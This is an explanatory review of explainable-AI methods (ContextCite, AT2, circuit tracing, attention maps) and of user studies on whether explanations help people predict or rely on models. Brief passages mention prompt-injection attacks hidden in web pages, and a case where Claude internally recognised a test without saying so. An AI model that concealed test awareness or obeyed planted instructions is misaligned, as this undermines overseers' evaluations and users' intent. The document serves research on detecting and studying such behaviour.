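Rollout was far ahead when pixels were deleted by setting them to zero, but came third of four when they were blurred. This may be because rollout picks out small, scattered patches, and blurring a small patch leaves traces of the faulty chips that the network can still detect. Setting pixels to zero makes sense for wafers, where zero means no chip, but photographs have no equivalent value. Even for wafers, one kind of deletion is not enough to conclude that rollout is faithful.

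The comparison also changes both the network and the explanation method, so it does not show that rollout would beat Grad-CAM on the same network. To separate these effects, the researchers applied the same method, RISE, to all four networks. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high scores to the parts that were visible when the network was confident. When deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 across the networks. It scored 0.093 on the vision transformer, where rollout had scored 0.221, so rollout had missed pixels that mattered, even in the test that suited it best. But RISE has an advantage in any deletion test because it finds important pixels by hiding them. SHAP has the same advantage in tests that mask words.

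Eggen and colleagues raise a different doubt. Tests of this kind measure how words or pixels affect the output, while attention weights describe how the network shares information internally. A map could therefore describe that sharing correctly and still score badly. They know of no widely accepted test of whether a map does describe it correctly, and they agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that changing a trained network's weights puts it in a state that training would not produce. An engineer who studies how a network works therefore has a good reason not to dismiss attention because of a poor deletion score. This matters less to someone who has to accept or reject one output, because they want to know what that output depended on.

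In a smaller experiment with 200 photographs of defective products, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared the maps with outlines of the actual defects. Rollout on the vision transformer matched them best, with an overlap of 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Grad-CAM on the other networks scored 0.102 to 0.141. But rollout also had the worst deletion score of the four, 0.770 against 0.413 to 0.671, which means it did worst at finding the pixels that its network relied on. The researchers trained each network only once, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, an inspector who compared the four maps with the products would probably have trusted the rollout map most, despite its deletion score.

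## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

A film-review classifier produces one label, whereas a large language model writes an answer of many words and may read several long documents first. With 5,000 tokens of documents and a 200-token answer, scoring the effect of every input token on every output token would give a million numbers. Most users just want to know which source a particular statement is based on.

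*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a model to write a statement from sources that support it. A statement could be said to rest on either kind. Suppose a news article reports a profit last year and a loss this year, and the model writes that the company made a profit this year. A search for support would find nothing, because no sentence in the article supports the statement. A search for causes should find the sentence about last year's profit, and a user who read it would see the mistake. Chatbots' citations are usually meant to show support, but a source can support a statement that the model actually took from its training.

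### Removing sentences and scoring the same answer

ContextCite looks for causes. It fits a local surrogate, as LIME does, but removes whole sentences from the documents:

1. Split the documents into sentences and choose a statement in the model's answer.
2. Make perturbed copies of the documents, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
3. Run the model on each copy with its original answer already filled in, and record the probability it gives to the chosen statement.
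4. Convert each probability to log-odds.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with one weight for each sentence, using the lasso to push most weights to zero.
6. Show the user the sentences with the largest weights.

The model does not write a new answer in step 3. It gives a probability to each token of the old one, and the probability of the statement is their product:

$$f(v)=\prod_{t=i}^{j} p\,(r_t \mid C_v, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

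Here $C_v$ is what remains of the documents, $Q$ is the user's question, and $r_i$ to $r_j$ are the tokens of the statement. If a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. If removing a sentence from the documents lowers the second token's probability to 0.2, the statement's probability falls to 0.09.

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so these two probabilities become −0.58 and −2.31. Log-odds can take any value, so a surrogate that predicts them can't produce an impossible probability like the one surrogate B gave for "not bad".

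The lasso reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate with only 32 runs. That is too few for an ordinary linear fit to determine 98 weights, but the lasso can estimate them when only a few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

ContextCite has no proximity weights, so a copy of the context that lacks half the sentences counts as much as one that lacks a single sentence. This helps when two sentences state the same fact. For example, the log-odds of the answer might be 3 if either sentence is present and −3 if both are missing.

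| Sentences present | Log-odds of the answer | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 4.5 |
| First only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 |

Removing one sentence at a time from the full text would give both sentences a score of 0, as if neither mattered. The surrogate gives each a weight of +3 (slightly less with the lasso), so the user sees both. But the weights also suggest that removing the first sentence would make the answer less likely, which is false if the second remains.

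### What ContextCite achieved, and at what cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. The answers came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both small by current standards. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they removed the one, three or five sentences that ContextCite scored highest for it. They also removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower the probability most.

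With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested, including gradients, removing one sentence at a time, and attention averaged over all heads and layers. Using up to 256 runs could improve it further. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so developers cannot assume that attention maps that work for one model will work for another.

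Both tests define importance as the effect of removing sentences. ContextCite is fitted to predict that same effect, so the tests favour it in the way deletion tests favoured RISE. This matters less here, because a user who asks what an answer depended on is asking roughly how it would change without the source. Documents with some sentences missing also look more like ordinary text than reviews with half their words missing, although removing a sentence may leave it unclear who a later "she" refers to.

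The method requires 32 to 256 extra runs of the model for each explanation. Each run is a single pass through the network because the answer already exists, but the model has to process long documents every time. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigns to given tokens, so an outsider cannot apply it to a service that returns only text.

One experiment tested ContextCite on attacks that hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore the user's question. When such an attack changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. Showing users what caused the answer is useful here, because a person can recognise a planted instruction on sight but would be unlikely to find it by reading all the text given to the model.

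The experiment closest to a decision users face tested whether ContextCite could help detect wrong answers. A statement may be false if the sentences that most influenced it do not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences ContextCite had selected and asked it whether its own answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two collections, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better with these sentences than with the full documents.

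Llama-3-8B took the place of the user in that experiment. A person might also benefit from reading three sentences instead of 98, but might take the highlighting as a sign that somebody had checked the answer, and accept it without reading the sentences. A sentence that the answer misrepresents can have as large a weight as one it reports correctly. And if a statement came from the model's training, all the weights should be close to zero, but a display that always highlights the top three sentences would hide this.

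### Why the first token dominates attention maps

Attention maps would avoid the extra runs, since the model has already computed the weights. But as Yeh and colleagues saw in GPT-2, many heads in large language models give most of their weight to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This leaves the other tokens almost invisible on the map.

A sink may be useful because a head's weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. Its key is also short, which would normally lead to low scores, but the scores are high because the key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. The first token can be an ordinary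 word such as "The" and need not be a special start marker.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that the sink keeps the tokens' vectors from mixing too much. After many layers, the vectors could become so alike that the network could no longer tell the tokens apart. A head that puts its weight on the first token, whose vector is nearly empty, leaves the other vectors almost unchanged. On this account, dark shading on the first token usually means that the head did very little at that step, which is the opposite of what most users would conclude.

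Future language models may not have attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a design that adds a gate to the attention step and has no sink. AttentionViz allows developers to hide the first token, but they still have to decide which of the remaining weights are worth examining.

### Learning which heads to count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use data to determine how much each attention head should count. They asked Phi-3.5-mini about a football report, and it correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Two others gave high weights to unrelated parts of the report, and when the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

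Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for each head. The score of a source $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source while the model writes the statement, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. An invented example with two heads shows the difference this can make.

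| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Attention from head B | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Coefficients of 2.0 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The software learns the coefficients from 2,000 training examples. It runs the model 32 times on each example, blocking attention to about half of the sources, chosen at random each time. It then fits the coefficients so that the scores predict as closely as possible how much blocking those sources changes the log-odds of the statement. AT2 is therefore also a surrogate, but it takes attention weights as inputs and doesn't need to be refitted for each new answer.

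Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, explaining an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a new surrogate takes 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 explanations. A developer who changes the model has to retrain AT2's coefficients.

The researchers compared AT2 with averaged attention on four collections of questions and news articles, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 consistently did better and came close to surrogates fitted separately to each answer with many runs. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also beat averaged attention on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers,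 where the sources included steps of that reasoning.

This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether attention is explanation. A language model's attention weights contain enough information to predict the effect of removing a source, but a user cannot read that information off an attention map, because someone first has to run removal experiments to find out which heads to count.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to a model that reasons about images. For each region of an image and each stretch of the model's text, a predictor takes the average attention from every head (1,152 numbers for a network with 32 layers of 36 heads) and estimates the effect of removing the region. The predictor is trained only on examples where the model's final answer was correct, so it could be less accurate when the answer is wrong, which is when users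 need help most.

### A surrogate built inside the network

ContextCite and AT2 identify the sources an answer depended on, but don't show how the model used them. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to show this with a different kind of surrogate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of the network with more readable ones and leave the rest in place.

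Besides its attention step, a transformer layer usually has a step called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The units in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs that has far more units, which they call features, but keeps most of them at zero for any given token. A feature might respond to the word "digital", or make the model more likely to write a word that starts with D. Training minimises

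$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\times\text{penalty for active features}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the substitute's output. As in LIME, one term rewards a close match and the other rewards simplicity. The original network with these substitutes in place is the replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for a small language model with 18 layers. The largest, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of the test prompts. They used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. This left out easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also left out the original's mistakes, so the test does not show how well the replacement model reproduces them.

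Fifty per cent is too low for a reliable explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights at the values the original network computed and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, so that the local model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence of faithfulness, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still work in different ways. To check, they changed features inside the original network and compared the effects with the local model's predictions. The two generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some exceptions.

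The explanation is a graph in which each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another's input. This contribution is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a "digital" feature has an activity of 4 and the weight is 0.5. It then adds 2 to the next feature's input. In one example, the small model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and wrote "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters.

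"National" hardly appeared in the graph, although the acronym begins with its first letter. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. Their method cannot show this because it holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can trace what information moved between positions but not why it moved. The corrections also appear in the graph as unexplained contributions.

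A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The software typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. This often still leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. The published diagrams are simpler because researchers have grouped similar features and named them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers an interactive display where anybody can explore such graphs for some openly available models, and describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

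### How much of a network anyone can explain

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treated a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to judge them by their text alone.

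Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Work on tiny networks shows how far off the original goal is. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports on a set of test networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center tried to understand. The largest one they more or less fully understood had 32 adjustable numbers. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed. The language model Llama-3-8B has about eight billion adjustable numbers.

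Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a vector of this activity in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions helped them find cases where Claude showed internal signs of recognising a test but did not mention it, which they confirmed by other methods. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description can read well without being faithful. Anthropic uses tools of this kind for monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

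Some researchers think the field gave up on the network's own units too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most of these units are readable without a second model. If this is right, researchers would not need to worry that a replacement model works differently from the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if every unit had a clear meaning, a user would still need a short account of how thousands of them produced one answer.

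A readable account is also easy to obtain by accident. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite reports that feature attribution and several methods for studying a network's internal units can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Running a method on an untrained network is therefore a useful check. If the explanation looks just as good as it does for the trained model, it cannot be describing anything the model learned.

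The evidence for ContextCite, AT2 and circuit tracing comes from tests on models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sources and measured probabilities, and Ameisen and colleagues changed features and measured the effects. These experiments did not test whether users who see the highlighted sentences or the graphs catch more wrong answers. A fairly simple test for ContextCite would give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, highlight the influential sentences for half of the participants, and record which answers each group accepts.

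## Do the displays help people predict or probe a model?

Someone who understands why a film-review classifier produces its labels should be able to predict how it will label a new review. Researchers call this simulatability, and they often use it to test whether people have learned anything from an explanation. They can check each prediction against the classifier's actual label, so the result does not depend on whether people feel that they understand. Predicting labels is also harder than the tasks in the LIME paper, where people chose between classifiers or repaired one, because a person can do both of those after spotting a few absurd words.

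*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two kinds of simulation test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict what the model will do after part of the input changes. For example, a rejected loan applicant attempts this when she wonders whether a higher credit score would have got her the loan.

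### Keeping the answer off the screen

Suppose people are asked to predict the label of the Eastwood review while looking at its LIME scores. Those scores add up to +0.57, so anyone could answer "positive" without reading the review or learning anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them. In their own forward test, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another.

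People can also predict a model's output fairly well by ignoring the model. If a classifier is right on 81 per cent of reviews, a person who judges every review correctly will predict its label 81 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they also made each prediction before and after seeing an explanation.

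Besides LIME, the researchers tested three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor looks for words or values that almost guarantee the label, prototypes show a similar training example, and the third method shows a series of small edits that ends by reversing the label. Without explanations, the students were right 62.7 per cent of the time on film reviews and 70.7 per cent on income. The table gives the change after explanations, in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error.

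| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototypes | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Series of edits | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on income records made a statistically reliable difference. When Hase and Bansal sorted the same answers by type of test, the only reliable difference came from prototypes in the counterfactual test (+9.5 points, ±8.6). With 20 comparisons across the two analyses, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance alone, so neither result is secure. But the margins are too wide to show that the other explanations are useless. LIME's true effect on film reviews could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

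If LIME works better on tables than on text, one plausible reason is that every record in a table has the same features. A student who sees the weight for education in 16 explanations can learn how education generally affects the model's predictions, whereas a weight for "bittersweet" is little help with a review that does not contain the word.

LIME can fail even on an edited version of the review it explains. The classifier classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's surrogate had a constant of 0.91 and gave each of five words a weight below 0.04, so removing all five would have left its output close to 0.91. The test version replaced three of those words, and the classifier classified it as negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing some kind of explanation. LIME scores only the words in the original, so it could not have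 shown the effect of the replacements.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Predicting a model that people can read

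When LIME's weights fail to help, the surrogate may be poor, or people may be unable to use weights at all. Testing people with a readable model separates these possibilities because the weights they see are the ones the model uses. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using a linear model of New York apartment prices in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

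Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same model estimates. The groups differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and whether its formula was visible. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed the model's estimate for each of 12 apartments, saw the estimate, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

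People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's estimates much more accurately than the other groups. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar limit with 1,000 people, whose accuracy fell as the model's output took more operations to work out.

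Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's formula to design the last apartment so that the model would overprice it. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. Anyone who read the formula could have noticed this, yet people who saw a formula corrected the estimate less than people who did not. The researchers got the same result with 750 new people after dividing the prices by ten to rule out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause.

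In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the difference disappeared. This time participants had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The fourth, with 800 people, tested two explanations for the change. One was that people in the first two experiments had stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's estimate, and that those who understood the formula would have guessed higher. The other was that the formula distracted them from the apartment. Without the guessing step, people who saw the formula still corrected the model less. The difference was no longer reliable when the screen warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

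This is consistent with distraction, although the researchers did not measure where people looked. They also counted any large downward correction as noticing a mistake, whether or not the person knew what had caused the mistake. The experiments used only one kind of model and one task, and the participants were members of the public, so an experienced valuer might do better. They still show that people who can predict a model don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. A list of surrogate weights could distract people in the same way.

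### Editing reviews to lower a model's confidence

People may learn something useful from an explanation without learning enough to predict a model's outputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) looked for such partial knowledge by letting people experiment with classifiers that labelled hotel reviews genuine or fake. People label such reviews correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, while a version of BERT was right on 89.8 per cent, so participants could not easily predict its labels by working out which reviews were fake.

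The 173 participants, recruited online, each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower its confidence in that label. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but not what the review said about the stay. The screen showed the classifier's updated confidence as they typed.

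Participants saw explanations only with the training reviews, after making their guess. The explanations were highlighted words, produced by LIME for one group and by Integrated Gradients for another. One test review followed every two training reviews, because Hase and Bansal's students had struggled to remember what they had learned.

Two more groups saw explanations from a global surrogate, a linear model that imitates BERT using one fixed weight for each word. Arora and colleagues trained it on BERT's labels for about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of them. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights. The other group saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words with the most weight for each label.

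The table shows how often each group correctly guessed BERT's label, and by how many percentage points its edits lowered BERT's confidence on the test reviews, when no explanation was available. Brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly, per cent | Fall in confidence on test reviews | Estimated difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
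| None | 57.1 | 9.2 (6.6 to 11.9) | |
| LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 (4.1 to 8.2) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 (7.7 to 13.3) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| Linear copy's weights | 60.5 | 14.9 (11.6 to 18.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| Linear copy's weights and word list | 55.7 | 23.6 (19.7 to 27.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

The last column adjusts for people having seen different sets of test reviews, so it does not exactly match a subtraction. Only the word list made a statistically reliable difference. With it, people reversed BERT's label on 31.6 per cent of test reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent without explanations. LIME's group did worse than the group without explanations, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Arora and colleagues describe the copy's weights as helpful even without the list, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

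No explanation reliably helped participants guess the classifier's output. This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's, because participants edited each review an average of 7.5 times and so saw how the classifier responded to about 225 texts. Their guesses did not improve even for a second, linear classifier whose actual weights they saw.

People can edit successfully without being able to predict because editing requires only a few true associations. Someone who has learned that mentions of family push BERT towards "fake" can delete them to lower the model's confidence in that label. To predict the label, they would have to weigh those mentions against everything else in the review. Editing is useful to an auditor looking for weaknesses and to anyone trying to get a fake review past the filter, but it is less useful to a user deciding whether to accept a single label.

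### Why the global surrogate taught more

People in the LIME group did use the highlights, with 67 per cent of their first substitutions falling on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, a larger share than in any other group. Yet even with the highlights on the screen, they lowered BERT's confidence by 10.2 points, compared with 10.7 for people without explanations. Replacing the words LIME highlighted evidently did not affect BERT much.

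Integrated Gradients was more useful during training, when its group's score fell by 16.5 points, a reliable improvement. But the benefit disappeared on the test reviews. The highlights helped people edit the review they were looking at, but people learned little from them that helped with later reviews.

A global surrogate gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs, so what people learn from one review applies to others. Its word list also includes words that are not in the review, which shows people what to add, whereas highlights mark only words already in the review. In the test phase, 18.2 per cent of insertions contained a word from the list.

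The experiment does not show that global surrogates always help people learn more about a model. No group saw a list made by averaging LIME's scores over many reviews, so the advantage may come from the short list rather than the linear copy. The result still poses a problem for Rudin's argument that people cannot trust a surrogate that is sometimes wrong. The copy disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight, but people who used its strongest words to edit reviews could shift BERT's output, which is also some evidence that the copy is faithful to BERT.

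### What people wrongly infer

People can draw false conclusions from a display even when everything on it is correct. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted disease risk and were simple enough to read, so the explanations could be exact. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

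One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. For the statement that the chart gave enough information to judge, 68 per cent of answers were right. The bars had no plus or minus signs, so they didn't show whether higher insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk, but many participants thought they did. People recognised such gaps most often with a different explanation, which described a small change that would reverse the output. Even then, only 39 per cent of answers were right, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options.

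People who misread the importance chart in this way were also more confident than those who saw its limits. Attention weights have no sign either, so attention maps could easily cause the same mistake, though the experiment did not include them.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of its 46 participants, all with technical training, misread the explanations they saw. Of the 46, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations of a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. People in a trial run had relied on their own beliefs about features such as crime, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

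SHAP's charts stretched their bars to fill the space, so a feature with a tiny effect could have a long bar, and some people thought it was important. LIME's charts gave a range for each feature, such as F1 below 0.26, and people were confused when another home in the same class had a different range. People also understood SHAP's explanations less well for a home that the network was less sure about. When 20 people were asked which of two homes had been harder, 15 chose the one the network was surer about, but none of those 15 had answered every question about the other home correctly.

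Participants then predicted the network's output for two homes that it misclassified. They got 20 of 48 answers right with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP, a difference that chance could explain. The number of correct answers rose to 31 with LIME and 23 with SHAP after participants saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of cases close to the border between classes. This suggests that developers should show people a model's mistakes as well as its successes. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes a second time, and no group repeated them without the extra examples, so practice may account for some of the gain.

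### Ratings, performance and mathematical scores

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to choose an explanation by asking users for ratings or running a deletion test. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether these measures agree in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The analysis included 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who each saw maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like outlines.

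For each of 12 categories, such as ostriches, participants saw three photographs with maps. They estimated what percentage of the category's photographs the classifier labelled correctly, then said which of six more photographs it would get right. The table compares their answers and ratings with three of the seven mathematical scores. The insertion score measures how far the classifier's confidence rises when software restores the highlighted pixels to a blurred photograph.

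| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the map, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs, per cent | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
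| Share of the map on the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The ratings did not reliably differ between the three maps. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy better than both other groups and made fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores. Neither the ratings nor a count of the best mathematical scores would have led a developer to choose Grad-CAM, the map that helped people most.

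The differences between groups were small, though, and even the best group was wrong about 37 per cent of the photographs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. No group worked without maps, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the maps helped. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Its map lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none behind it, although everyone also saw the original photograph above the map.

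Kares and colleagues also compared the scores with people's estimates category by category. For two of the three maps, people's estimates tended to be better in categories with better deletion scores, but for LIME they tended to be worse in categories with better insertion scores. With only 12 categories, a few unusual ones could have produced these patterns.

A program can also stand in for the user, which avoids recruiting people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to predict the target's outputs with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to measure how useful the explanations are. If the second model is right 80 per cent of the time with explanations and 74 per cent without, the score is 6 points. The second model also receives explanations during the test, and these can reveal the label through the choice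 of words, although the paper justifies including them on the grounds that a list of words from the input adds no information. For example, a list that picks "superb" out of a mixed review points to "positive", much as the LIME scores did for the Eastwood review.

Language models can also stand in for users without special training. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses them alongside people in a before-and-after test like Hase and Bansal's, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts their counterfactual version. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanation. A capable language model might, for instance, label the review itself and assume that the classifier would agree. Hase and Bansal kept this strategy from working for their students by making the classifier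 wrong on half of the test inputs.

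## Do the displays lead people to rely on AI more appropriately?

Most users see a model's output and have to decide whether to accept it. They never have to predict it, and being able to do so may not help them decide. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model did not carry over to the real task.

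To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a group that sees the same advice without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of SHAP for lacking such a group. Five anaesthesiologists judged from records of past operations whether the patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. They did better with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither. But nobody saw the prediction alone, so the explanation may have added nothing.

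### Reviews and exam questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included the missing group. Ribeiro, who had introduced LIME, was one of the researchers. They paid people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the US law-school admission test. Each group had about 100 people.

For the reviews, the AI was a model related to BERT, and the explanation highlighted the words that mattered most in a LIME surrogate. For the exam answers, a researcher wrote the explanations instead of taking them from a surrogate or attention, because no software could produce sensible ones. The researcher also wrote persuasive reasons for wrong answers.

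The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as the participants. It was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and 13 of the 20 exam questions. On the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they got more than 90 per cent right, so copying the AI's answers was not enough to earn it.

People working alone judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly. People shown the AI's answer and its stated confidence got 89 per cent right, and those also shown LIME's highlights got 88 per cent. Explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy on the book reviews or the exam questions either.

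The averages combine two opposite effects. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer tended to do better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but they did worse on the beer reviews and the exam questions when it was wrong. On a yes/no task such as the beer reviews, this means they accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Since the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, accepting one percentage point more of the right advice offsets accepting about five points more of the wrong advice. Final accuracy can therefore stay the same while people become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

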